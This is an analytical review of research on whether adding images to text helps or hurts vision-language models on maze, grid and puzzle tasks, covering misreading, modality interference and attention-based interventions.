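The fall from 10.2% to 2.8%, which is 7.4 percentage points or 73% in relative terms, shows how much worse the model did with an image instead of a text grid. It doesn't show what happens when a model has both. Kaesberg and colleagues describe the last condition in the main text as text together with rendered images, but they write twice in the appendix that the image replaces the text grid. The prompt printed there keeps the rules, the current position and the legal moves as text, and gives the layout of the puzzle only in the picture.

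The printed prompts may also contain an error. The message template for each step numbers the moves 0 for right, 1 for up, 2 for left and 3 for down, but the instructions for the image condition use 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left. If the experiment used both as printed, a model following the image instructions could have answered 0 for up and moved right. The template also accepts direction names, so we can't tell how often this happened, if it did at all.

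Such a mix-up would push the score towards that of random moves, and the image score is very close to it. A program that picked legal moves at random solved 2.4% of the puzzles, two fewer puzzles than Qwen3-VL-32B solved with images. The people in the earlier study used the same kind of picture, so the pictures contain enough information to solve the puzzles.

Almost all of the fall comes from easy puzzles. At the lowest of the five difficulty levels, Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 35% of the puzzles from text and 12% from images. At the two highest levels, which contain 175 of the 500 puzzles, it solved almost none in either format. A model that already fails with text can't do much worse with an image, so harder puzzles don't necessarily make a better test.

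In their 2026 benchmark MentisOculi, Zeller and colleagues tested models on Rush Hour, a puzzle in which cars slide on a crowded grid until one of them can leave. According to *A failure of Imagination*, the models did worse on this puzzle with visual context than without it. This agrees with the CrossMath result, but it is weak evidence without the size of the loss or the exact inputs.

### How better text reasoning changes the effect of an image

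SpatialEval's maze scores were hard to interpret because most models could barely do the task. Balachandran and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length improved results on all eight of their tasks, which include SpatialEval's text mazes and maps. They describe DeepSeek R1, o1 and o3-mini as consistently strong across tasks, although scores varied between datasets. The comparison of formats is worth repeating with such models, because text-only results can't show whether a picture would have helped or hurt them.

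A high text-only score leaves less room for an image to improve it. A model that answers 45% of questions correctly from text alone could gain at most 55 points from an image, while one that answers 80% correctly could gain at most 20.

At the same time, a model that reads text better has more correct answers to lose when the image is added. The table shows the earlier toy case at different levels of text-only accuracy. The model picks at random whenever its two readings disagree, and its image reading is still right 60% of the time.

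| Text-only accuracy | Mistakes the image could correct | Correct answers it could spoil | Accuracy with both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 33% | 18% | 52.5% | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 12% | 32% | 70.0% | −10.0 points |
| 95% | 3% | 38% | 77.5% | −17.5 points |

Every row has the same image, and the model uses it in the same way. Only the model's skill with text differs, and that is enough to turn a gain from the image into a loss. If models improve faster at reasoning from text than at reading images, redundant images should do more harm over time, unless the models also learn when to ignore them.

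On CrossMath, the first part of this condition seems to hold. Xu and colleagues found that text-only accuracy rose clearly with model size, while image-only accuracy hardly changed among the medium and large models. An added picture could therefore lower accuracy more in larger models. Qwen3.6-Plus may have become better at limiting this loss, although a single score with both inputs is weak evidence.

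Reasoning models may also have less trouble with images in other tasks. *TokenSwap* (2026) tests models on texts in which pictures replace some of the words. Reasoning models scored on average 10.1 percentage points lower on these texts than on the originals, while other models often lost more than 15. But recognizing a pictured object is closer to SpatialEval's task of naming the animal in a cell than to solving an equation grid. Qwen3.5-Plus lost 80 points on equation grids when a picture replaced the text.

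Random variation between answers makes it harder to tell what effect an image has. Balachandran and colleagues ran each model five times on every question. When they counted a question as solved only if all five answers were right, scores were 10 to 20 points below the average. Many answers therefore change between runs on the same input. If a model solves a maze from text but fails when a picture is added, the picture may not be the reason. To find out how many answers an image corrects or spoils, a researcher has to compare the changes when the image is added with the changes between repeated runs on text alone.

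Repeated attempts can also raise scores. When Kaesberg and colleagues let o4-mini try each SPaRC puzzle eight times from text, at least one attempt was correct for 35.0% of the puzzles, compared with 15.8% for a single attempt. The 35.0% is an upper limit on what the model could score with eight attempts, because it can't always tell which one is right. If a picture improves a score, part of the reason could be that it prompts the model to work through the problem a second time. A second attempt from text would be a useful comparison.

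### Which models have been tested?

The table below gives the later results that have scores for both formats. Changes are in percentage points from the text-only score, and only the first row shows the effect of adding an image.

| Study | Model | Task | Formats compared | Problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-Plus | CrossMath, whole puzzles | Text-only and image-plus-text | 250 | −18.0 |
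| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-Plus | CrossMath, whole puzzles | Text-only and image-only | 250 | −80.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, before training | CrossMath, whole puzzles | Text-only and image-only | 250 | −40.8 |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | o4-mini | SPaRC, full path at once | Text grid and screenshot | 500 | −7.0 |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | Spatial-Gym, one step at a time | Text grid and rendered image | 500 | −7.4 |

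None of these studies tests the strongest models of autumn 2026 on the same maze, map or grid with and without a redundant image, and none repeats SpatialEval's comparison of three formats on them. The evidence that a redundant image lowers recent models' scores therefore comes mainly from one model family and one kind of puzzle. That is too little to tell whether the newest models from other companies lose as much or have overcome the problem.

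Such models appear to use images when they need them. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) is a collection of human-written puzzles, 100 of which come with images. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 24 points for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and by 35 points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. These images usually carry information that the text lacks, so the result doesn't show how a redundant image would affect accuracy.

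The eleven geometry puzzles in this set come closer to such a test. Opus 5.5 solved seven of them with the images and seven without, for no net gain. GPT-6.1 Sol gained at least 34 points on the same puzzles, which means it solved at least four more with the images. The text may have been enough for Opus 5.5 but not for GPT-6.1 Sol, or Opus 5.5 may have guessed well or already known some of the answers. With only eleven puzzles, much of this difference between the models could also be due to chance.

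## Why do models often do worse from the image than from the text?

To solve a maze from a picture, a VLM has to identify which squares are walls and where the start and exit are, and then find a route. It can fail at either step, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

A researcher can separate the steps by replacing the picture with a correct text grid, so that the model has the layout and only needs to search it. If the model still fails, the picture isn't the cause. If it now solves mazes that it couldn't solve from the picture, it could already search them but had trouble getting the layout from the picture. The separation is imperfect because the model also has to read the text grid, and flattened rows can be hard to read.

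Even a small error rate per square makes it hard to recover a whole layout from an image. If a model read each square correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get every square right in 78% of 5-by-5 mazes, 53% of 8-by-8 mazes and 2% of 20-by-20 mazes. A misread square far from the route may do no harm, but one false gap in a wall can lead the model to take a short cut that doesn't exist.

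### Replacing a maze picture with a text grid

MazeBench, the benchmark in *From Pixels to BFS*, has 110 computer-generated mazes in the style of old video games. The 100 core mazes are at most 13 by 13 squares, and the ten harder ones are 20 by 20. A model has to decide whether the player can reach the treasure and, if so, give the length of the shortest route and an exact list of moves. There is no partial credit. The paper counts 19 combinations of model and reasoning setting, which apparently excludes two later runs in its results table.

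For two of Anthropic's models, there are also scores on the 100 core mazes with a correct text grid in place of the picture:

| Model | Input | Added reasoning | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Image | none | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Image | low | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Text grid | low | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Image | low | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Image | medium | 29 |
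| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text grid | low | 90 |

In the paper's headline comparison, Sonnet 4.6 rises from 6 to 80, but the two runs differ in reasoning setting as well as input. With both runs at the low setting, it rises from 2 to 80. Opus 4.7 used low effort in both runs, and its difference of 59 points is far larger than the margin of about 11 points for 100 mazes. It also wrote about half as much when it had the text grids, so it didn't do better just by working longer.

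The image scores may be weaker than they look. In 28 of the core mazes the treasure can't be reached, and a model solves such a maze by saying so. A program that always gave this answer would apparently score 28, close to the 31 that Opus 4.7 got from pictures. This doesn't mean Opus 4.7 answered this way, and no such shortcut could explain the scores of 80 and 90 from text.

A transcript from Claude Opus 4.6, which solved only 4 core mazes from pictures, shows how a reading error leads to a faulty search. The maze has 8 by 8 squares. The model first wrote out a grid with ten rows, with the start in the second row and the treasure at the right-hand end of the first. It tried going straight right, hit a wall in its own grid, and backed up. Its next route went right, down, right seven more times and up twice, a total of 11 moves. It checked other routes, found none shorter, and settled on 11.

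The search was orderly, but the route ends eight columns to the right of where it began, and no two squares in a maze eight columns wide are more than seven columns apart. The route therefore couldn't fit into the real maze wherever the walls were, and searching the same grid more carefully wouldn't have helped. Opus 4.6 also read a 5-by-5 maze as 7 by 7 and a 9-by-9 maze as 11 by 11. All three sizes are too large by two, as if the model had added a border on every side, although three examples are too few to be sure.

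These errors also occur outside mazes. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) attributes about 80% of VLMs' failures on abstract pattern puzzles to misperceived objects. That figure comes from people reading the models' written reasoning, which may not always reflect what caused the answer.

### When reasoning makes the difference

Reading the image isn't always the main obstacle. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 core mazes from pictures at medium reasoning effort, but only 15 with no added reasoning. The pictures were the same, so they alone can't explain the difference. At medium effort, the model could have solved at most 4 more mazes from a text grid.

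*From Pixels to BFS* concludes that without added reasoning, GPT-5.5 reads the maze well enough but fails to plan a path. In that setting it solved all eight mazes with few or no walls, but only 2 of the 15 in a group where walls filled a quarter of the available squares. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an almost empty maze hardly tests whether a model can place walls. Added reasoning also gives a model room to write out the grid before it searches, so it could improve both reading and planning. There is no text-grid score for GPT-5.5 without added reasoning, which would have shown whether the problem was reading the maze or planning the path.

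On the 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 4 of 10 at medium effort, and 3 of those 4 had no route. It failed two mazes because it ran out of space for the answer. On three others, it gave the right length, but the scoring program rejected its route. The model may have misread a wall, but the program stores at most 50 shortest routes for each maze, so it could also have rejected a correct one.

Prompting did little to change how the models worked. When told to trace the route by eye and not convert the picture into a text grid, GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes, compared with 19 under the usual prompt. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the maze row by row anyway. For a model that works this way, a correct text grid replaces the one it would have written itself, often with mistakes.

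MazeBench didn't test the picture and the text grid together, so we don't know how adding the picture would affect Opus 4.7's score of 90.

### Difficulty in counting rows and columns

More recent tests show which part of reading a board goes wrong. *Lost in the Grid* compares seven VLMs on 225 mazes. These are the results for three of them when they had to give the whole route at once:

| Model | From the image | From the text grid | Image minus text |
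|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3% | 82.2% | +7.1 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8% | 98.7% | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8% | 48.9% | −35.1 points |

The two proprietary models no longer do worse from the image than from the text, and GPT-6.1 may do slightly better. They also scored about the same from both inputs on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. VLMs therefore do not always do much worse from images, although the small open model still does.

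To find the cause, the researchers asked the models for the row and column of a marked square on a Sokoban board. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered correctly 83.3% of the time from text and 23.3% from pictures. Adding row and column numbers along the picture's edges raised accuracy to 75.4%. Nearly half of the model's wrong answers were off by one square, as we would expect from miscounting. Accuracy also fell from 40.4% on 6-by-6 boards to 8.8% on 12-by-12 boards. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports a similar effect in two proprietary models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which copied 3-by-3 grids of coloured cells perfectly but came close to random guessing at 32 by 32.

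The edge numbers also helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking find routes. It solved 38.7% of the mazes from numbered pictures, compared with 13.8% from plain ones. The numbers add no information about the maze itself, so the model must have improved because it could index the squares better.

Training provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained this model's vision encoder and merger on 20,000 questions about what Sokoban boards contain and where, and left the language backbone unchanged. The model's score on maze pictures rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, although the training included no mazes or route-finding. The backbone could evidently search many of these mazes once it received better visual tokens. The trained model also did better from pictures than from text, where it scored 52.0%.

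Testing only on Sokoban would have hidden most of this problem. The untrained model solved only 8.9% of the levels from text, so it could lose at most 8.9 points when the picture replaced the text, and it lost 7.6. Some other open models had a different problem. They failed to predict the result of a single move even from a text grid, and training one of them to read pictures better didn't help it solve levels.

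Even GPT-6.1 had trouble with some pictures. It located 97.5% of marked squares on maze boards with textured tiles and grid lines, but only 43.3% on boards with flat colours and no lines. Adding row and column numbers raised the latter figure to 88.8%.

### Symbols and squares in an image

Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, studied this effect of drawing style by having three VLMs copy out fifteen grids as text. Each grid had 15 by 15 cells, either filled or empty. One version showed filled cells as # and empty cells as full stops, and the other used black and white squares with no lines between them. Both versions were images, so the models had to read both the symbols and the squares through the vision encoder.

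Levental scored the copies with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of the cells a model marked as filled that really were filled. Recall (R) is the share of the filled cells that it marked. Then

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

| Model | F1, text symbols | F1, filled squares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 53.8 points |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 44.8 points |
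| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 34.1 points |

F1 is more informative here than the share of cells copied correctly. On average, about 60 of the 225 cells were filled, so a blank copy would get about 73% of cells right. The three models got between 66% and 73% right when copying from the squares, no better than a blank copy. Claude marked about 45 cells per grid and had an F1 of 29.6%, not far above the 23% or so that would come from placing 45 marks at random on an average grid.

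Levental then printed a small 1 in every black square and a 0 in every white one, and tested the models on three of the grids. F1 rose from about 35% to 79.6% for Claude and from about 29% to 85.7% for Gemini. Levental writes that the labels made ChatGPT worse, but the paper's table gives about 39% without labels and 51.1% with them, so ChatGPT seems to have improved too, though much less.

Levental's explanation is that VLMs locate things in an image much better when they can recognize them as text. But the labels also put a visible mark in every previously blank white cell, which makes the cells easier to count. Grid lines would also mark the cells, yet they hardly helped Claude, which supports Levental's explanation. A test with a dot or small circle in each cell would distinguish the two explanations.

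*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) warns against relying too much on this experiment, because it comes from a single-author preprint and used the models' consumer websites. Levental ran each condition once, except for a second run with Gemini, and reported the better of the two Gemini runs. The differences are too large to dismiss, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

SpatialEval's maze pictures also consist of plain coloured squares. This drawing style may have caused some of the models' difficulty, and the same mazes drawn differently might have been easier to read.

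### Errors that remain when the layout is correct

*VSP* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already tested an earlier generation of models with text in place of pictures. In its maze tasks, a player has to cross a board, from 3 by 3 to 8 by 8 squares, without falling into a hole. Other tasks involve stacks of coloured blocks. Scores rose on every task when text replaced the pictures, but Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision still did poorly on the tasks that required reasoning, even though the text gave it the correct layout.

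The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because one of the text versions listed the row and column of the player, the goal and every hole. With that version, the model can check whether a square has a hole by searching a short list, which is much less work than reading a text grid.

The models' picture scores suggest that they have severe problems reading the images. Each square had a 20% chance of being a hole, so a program that took a shortest route to the goal and ignored the holes would solve about 61% of the mazes, averaged over the six sizes. GPT-4o, the best model, averaged 38%, so it must often have gone wrong before the holes mattered. In a separate task, it correctly named the direction of the player from the goal only 67% of the time.

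In *Seeing Isn't Enough*, Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026) found a drop in accuracy that difficulty with reading or searching doesn't fully explain. They rendered 500 maths problems as images of black text on a white background. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.5% from the original text and 70.9% from the images. When it first transcribed each image and then worked from its own transcription, it solved 76.4%. So the model could read and solve the problems, but it did worse when it had to do both at once.

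Lau and colleagues also point out that 92% of this model's wrong answers from images were on problems it had transcribed correctly. That figure adds little, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly and would have got many of them wrong from text as well. The comparison with the model's own transcriptions is better evidence, and it fits the CrossMath result, where models copied puzzles well but often failed to solve them from the picture.

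A text grid can therefore remove two difficulties: misreading the picture and reasoning directly from visual tokens. We can't tell how much of Opus 4.7's 59-point gap on MazeBench comes from each. The wrong grids in the Opus 4.6 transcripts suggest that misreading was the larger problem for Anthropic's models of that period. The loss of about 5 points in the maths test is also much smaller than the MazeBench gap, although maths is a different task.

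Misreading images explains why adding a picture to accurate text often doesn't help. Opus 4.7 missed only 10 of the 100 core mazes from text, and a picture would probably have corrected few of those, because the model solved only 31 mazes from pictures. But misreading doesn't explain why adding a picture would lower the score, since Opus 4.7 could ignore the picture and still solve 90.

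## Is the redundant image ignored, or does it interfere?

When an added picture lowers a model's score, the cause could be the longer input, the content of the picture, or a change in how much the model reasons. Experimenters can separate these causes by keeping the text and the question fixed and changing only the image.

### What each explanation predicts

The text can come with no image, a blank image, random noise, a mismatched image or the original image. The table shows how each image should change accuracy compared with no image, if all the images are the same size.

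| Image added to the text | If the model ignores images | If extra tokens distract it | If image content competes with the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | No change | Lower | No change |
| Noise | No change | Lower | Little change |
| Mismatched | No change | Lower | Lower |
| Original | No change | Lower | Higher or lower, depending on how well the model reads it |

Testing a model with a mismatched picture can fail to detect even a strong influence from images. In the earlier toy case, the model is right 80% of the time from text and picks at random when its text and image readings disagree, so its score is the average of the two readings' accuracies. If both answers are equally common, a mismatched picture leads to the right answer half the time by luck, and the model scores 65%.

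| Accuracy from the original picture alone | Text and original | Text and mismatched | Text and blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 60% | 70% | 65% | 80% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 65% | 80% |

In the first row, replacing the original picture with a mismatched one does not change accuracy, even though the model follows the picture in half of all disagreements. The model reads the original picture no better than chance, so a mismatched one does not lower accuracy further. The picture's influence shows only when it is replaced with a blank image.

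### Noise and mismatched images in SpatialEval

Besides removing the picture, Wang and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise (random pixel values) or a mismatched picture chosen at random. They didn't test a blank image.

Replacing the original maze image with noise raised LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B's maze accuracy by 6.5 percentage points and helped several other VLMs too. Mismatched pictures also raised several models' maze scores. If the noise image was the same size as the original, both added the same number of visual tokens, so the token count can't explain the gain, and something about the content of the maze picture must have lowered the score.

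Replacing the original picture with noise raised LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B's average accuracy over the three maze questions from about 27% to about 34%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the replacement only took the model from below chance to chance. The gain doesn't mean that the picture had stopped the model from reading the text maze.

Much of this change could have come from the yes-or-no question about the exit. With the original picture, the model scored 33% on that question, the score it would get by always giving the less common answer. If noise made it switch to the other answer on about six mazes in ten, its average would rise by 6.5 points even if it read the mazes no better.

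Mismatched pictures couldn't have lowered scores much on that question either. If two thirds of the mazes have the same answer, as the clusters of scores suggest, two randomly chosen mazes share an answer 56% of the time (⅔² + ⅓²), so a model that answered perfectly from the wrong picture would still score 56%. Three of the eight VLMs scored only 33% to 36% with the matching picture.

Wang and colleagues take the mismatched-image result to mean that VLMs don't rely heavily on visual information when the text is sufficient. The models may get few of their correct answers from the picture, but it can still have a large effect on their answers, including by making them wrong. A model that ignored images would score the same with or without one, but LLaVA-1.6-34B gained 20 points on grids when the picture was absent. This result is more reliable than the maze results because the model could answer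 well over half of the grid questions from text.

The comparisons don't show whether the extra tokens caused part of the harm. Wang and colleagues compare each replacement with the original picture, but testing the token explanation requires comparing noise or a blank image with no image at all.

### Blank images and unrelated images

*TokenSwap* makes this comparison for multiple-choice knowledge questions. Its control condition keeps the full text and puts plain white images before it. These images match the size and number of the pictures that replace words in the main test (four or five per question on average), so they add the same number of visual tokens.

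With white images, all nine models tested stayed within 1.0 percentage point of their text-only accuracy. Four did slightly better and five slightly worse. With about 1,500 questions, such small differences could easily be due to chance. The result also held when the questions were hard for the model. InternVL3-1B answered 50.2% correctly from text and 49.3% with white images. Accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of white images increased.

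This makes it less likely that token count alone causes losses of 10 or 20 points on grids, but doesn't rule it out. Unlike a knowledge question, a text grid requires the model to work with exact distances between tokens, for example to find the square below another. White images placed before the grid don't change those distances, but they do make the input longer. Only the same control on mazes or grids would show whether the added length matters.

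The content of an image can matter even when it has nothing to do with the question. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added several kinds of irrelevant image to text questions. These are the results for four models on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Model | Random pixels | Black image | White image | Unrelated real image |
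|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.9% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.4% | 62.5% | 63.4% | 56.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.9% | 68.0% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

The first three models scored nearly the same with all the images without content, but 5 to 8 points lower with the real image than with random pixels. LLaVA-1.5-13B also scored about 3 points lower with random pixels than with a white image, so noise may not be a fully neutral control. Screenshots of unrelated apps lowered scores more than the other real images did. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.3% with them, nearly 17 points below its score with random pixels. Screenshots usually contain words and numbers, which may compete more directly with the text of a question. If so, pictures of equation grids could have a similar effect.

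Training can remove most of this interference. Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a mixture of tasks, including text questions with irrelevant images, and rewarded it for keeping its answers stable when the irrelevant input changed. Before training, the model scored 8.4 points lower with an unrelated real image than with random pixels. Afterwards, the gap was 1.2 points. Screenshots, which were not part of the training, lowered its score by 0.2 points. The images still added visual tokens, so the loss can't be an unavoidable result of a longer input.

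An unrelated photograph may cause this loss by disturbing how the model processes the text or by making one of the options seem more likely. A simple choice between a reading of the image and a reading of the text doesn't describe the loss well, because such a photograph usually offers no answer to a science question.

### Which answers does an irrelevant image change?

Accuracy alone can hide an image's effect, because answers that become wrong can be offset by others that become right. *MoGround* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted how many of a model's correct text-only answers became wrong when an irrelevant image was added. On exam-style reading questions, the rate ranged from 0.7% to 8.8% across seven open VLMs. It was lowest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got 91% right from text, and highest for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which got 66% right.

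The same pattern appeared when they added irrelevant captions to questions about images. Across 70 combinations of model, type of material and input format, the share of correct answers lost rose as accuracy without the irrelevant input fell (r = −0.90). They fitted a straight line, roughly

share lost (%) = 27 − 0.26 × accuracy (%).

The line gives a loss of about 3% of correct answers for a model with 93% accuracy. Qwen3.5-Plus dropped 18 points on CrossMath, so it lost at least 19% of the answers it would otherwise have got right. Claude 3 Opus lost at least 7% on SpatialEval's grids, compared with about 2% on the line.

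These comparisons are rough because the line comes mostly from small open models answering multiple-choice questions. Still, they suggest that a relevant picture the model reads badly does more harm than an irrelevant one. We would expect this if the picture's content competes with the text, since misreading a puzzle picture gives the model a wrong answer to the question it has to solve.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the content of an irrelevant caption mattered more than its length. When they replaced captions with other text of the same length, such as the same words in random order, models lost fewer correct answers. They added text to an image, whereas the usual maze comparison adds an image to text, but their result is also evidence against input length as the main cause.

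### Could an image make the model reason less?

An image could also lower accuracy by making a model answer too quickly. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found this effect when they gave VLMs questions as images of text. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters per response when given text but only 32 when given images. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy was 93.6% with text and 30.7% with images.

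The model could read these problems well enough to solve them. When it transcribed each image and then received its transcription as a new text prompt, it solved 94.8% of the problems. Calculation errors also made up a larger share of mistakes with images than with text (16.7% compared with 11.1%), as we would expect if models skipped intermediate steps.

Sun and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce its own correct text-based solutions when given the same problems as images. Accuracy on images rose to 92.7% when they left the vision encoder unchanged, and to 85.3% when they trained only the vision encoder. Better visual features can therefore also restore much of the accuracy, so the language backbone may not be the only source of the problem.

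The effect varies widely between models, and also between tests. On the same maths problems, GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% from text and 96.5% from images, and InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.3% from both. Lau and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B lost only about 5 points when they turned a different set of maths problems into images.

These tests replace the text with an image, so we don't know whether adding an image to the text also shortens a model's reasoning. Shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain the losses in SpatialEval, where the prompt told models to answer before explaining. It is a more plausible cause in CrossMath, where the equations form chains that depend on one another.

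An image can increase the amount of reasoning as well as reduce it. On MazeBench, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote more when given mazes as pictures than as text grids, perhaps because it had to transcribe each picture first.

To test this explanation for redundant images, researchers would need to compare how many tokens a model writes before its final answer on the same mazes when given text alone, text with a white image, and text with the original picture. *From Pixels to BFS* reports tokens per solved maze, for example 2,285 for Opus 4.7 with text grids. That measure isn't enough because an added picture can change which mazes the model solves, and harder mazes may need more tokens.

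Shorter responses with the picture wouldn't prove that shorter reasoning lowers accuracy, since a useful picture could also shorten responses by making the maze easier to solve. A better test would require the model to write out the route square by square in every condition. If the picture still lowered accuracy when the model wrote just as much, shorter reasoning couldn't be the whole cause. If the loss disappeared, that would support the explanation.

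More reasoning may not protect a model from irrelevant input. When Zhou and colleagues asked VLMs to reason before answering questions about images, irrelevant captions made the models lose 12.0% of their correct answers on average, up from 7.6% without that request. The models were small and the irrelevant input was text, so the result may not apply to current reasoning models given a redundant maze picture.

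### When the image and text contradict each other

A direct test of competition would give a model a text maze and a picture with different answers, and record which one it gives. The recent maze and grid tests don't do this. CrossMath pairs each puzzle with its own picture, while *Lost in the Grid* and MazeBench give the maze either as text or as an image. SpatialEval's mismatched pictures appear to be the closest published test, but Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell whether a model's wrong answer was correct for the maze in the picture or wrong for both.

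*Words or Vision* (2025) offers a better way to score such a test. It records a model's answers from the image alone and from the text alone, and keeps only the questions where the two answers differ. It then counts how often the answer to the combined input matches the image-only answer, the text-only answer or neither.

This method takes the model's misreadings into account. Suppose the route has two turns in the text's maze and four in the picture's, but the model counts three when given only the picture. If it also answers three when given both, it has probably followed the picture. Comparing its answer with the true answers would miss this, because three is wrong for both mazes.

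Tests with ordinary images suggest that the result would depend on the model. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) paired images with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat, and asked models to report what was in the image or what the caption said. Models often reported the same source regardless of which one they were asked about. Some favoured the image and others the caption, so a general preference for text can't explain how all VLMs behave.

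An image and a text can interfere with each other even when they agree. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested six models on pictures of unusual scenes, with and without a correct description. The description lowered accuracy by 8.4 to 13.6 points for GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, and raised it by 2.2 to 20.7 points for the other three. However, the study added text to images rather than images to text.

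Some models now solve mazes well enough to test which input they follow when the text and image contradict each other. In *Lost in the Grid*, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all the mazes in either format, so misreading would explain few of its choices in such a test. The task also has to be easy enough from text. Sokoban is too hard in that format for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but the model solved 84.4% of mazes from text when it could move a few steps at a time and see the updated board.

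A conflict test would also have to let the model report that the two mazes don't match. A model that points out the contradiction has evidently compared the inputs. If a multiple-choice question offered only the two mazes' answers, the model would have to pick one, and it would be scored as if it had relied on a single source.

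## How are visual tokens used inside the model?

Wang and colleagues apply their translation idea to the SpatialEval results as a whole. They think current VLMs translate the image into the language model's space and do all their reasoning there. If so, a model that already has a written description of the image would gain little from its own, poorer translation.

This would explain why models often do worse from an image than from text, and why adding the image rarely helps. Like misreading, it doesn't explain why adding the image can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues base the idea on accuracy scores, which many other faults could also produce.

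Measurements inside open models can test the hypothesis more directly. If it is right, the vectors of the visual tokens should come to resemble those of an equivalent text, and the model should then process both in the same way. Making the visual vectors more like text should also raise accuracy. If models instead answered spatial questions with information that stays in the visual tokens in a form unlike text, that would count against the hypothesis.

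### Measuring attention and changing the model

A language backbone processes its input in a series of steps called layers, and each layer updates the vector at every position in the sequence. Part of the update comes from attention, which lets a position collect information from itself and earlier positions. The model gives each of those positions j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

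w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_i).

The position then receives an average of vectors computed from the other positions, weighted in this way. Each layer does this in several parallel units called attention heads.

A model may still use a visual token that has a small attention weight. The token's contribution depends on the size of its vector as well as its weight. Information can also reach the answer indirectly, passing from the image to the words of the question and from those words to the answer.

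Activation patching gives stronger evidence. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the answer changes to the one the copied vector implies, the model's answer depended on that vector, at least for those inputs.

### The amount of attention and its location

In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured attention in LLaVA-1.5 on WhatsUp, a benchmark of questions about where one object is in relation to another. The model turns each image into 576 visual tokens, which made up about 90% of the input but received only about 10% of the attention from the first token of the answer, averaged over all heads. With these round numbers, the average text token received about 81 times as much attention as the average visual token.

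Chen and colleagues suggest that expectations from text often outweigh what the image shows. But some of the attention to text may have little to do with its content, since earlier work they cite found that language models attended heavily to the initial tokens of their input. Averaging over all heads can also obscure a few that do most of the spatial processing. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that few heads specialized in spatial functions across several families of VLM. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it.

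Accuracy fell slightly when Chen and colleagues increased attention to the visual tokens, which should have helped if too little attention caused the errors. They added the same constant to the attention scores of all visual tokens, which at most doubled those tokens' weights before the model rescaled all weights to sum to 1. Doubling the weights would raise a 10% share of attention to about 18%. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to as low as 56.7% on one set of simple images and from 73.1% to 70.9% on another.

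The location of the attention better predicted whether the model answered correctly. Chen and colleagues used an object detector to mark the objects in the question, then measured how well the attention overlapped with them. At layer 17, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with 52% in the first layer. This is a correlation, and the overlap may partly distinguish easy relations from hard ones, because the model was better at "left" and "right" than at other relations.

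They then redistributed attention within the image by multiplying the scores of the visual tokens. Multiplying changes the ratio between the weights of two visual tokens, whereas adding a constant to both scores leaves it the same. If one token has four times the weight of another, multiplying the scores by 2 makes the ratio 16 to 1, and multiplying by 0.5 makes it 2 to 1. One version used a single factor for each dataset. The other, AdaptVis, sharpened the attention when the model was confident in its answer and spread it out when it wasn't.

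These are the results on images of a small object to the left of, to the right of, on or under a larger one:

| Model | Unchanged | One factor | AdaptVis | All four relations correct, unchanged | All four relations correct, AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 60.3% | 64.5% | 84.9% | 0% | 30.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 48.2% | 97.0% | 98.2% | 0% | 57.0% |

The last two columns show how often a model was right about all four arrangements of the same pair of objects. A model that only switched from one default answer to another would still score 0%, so the change in attention must have helped these models tell the pictures apart.

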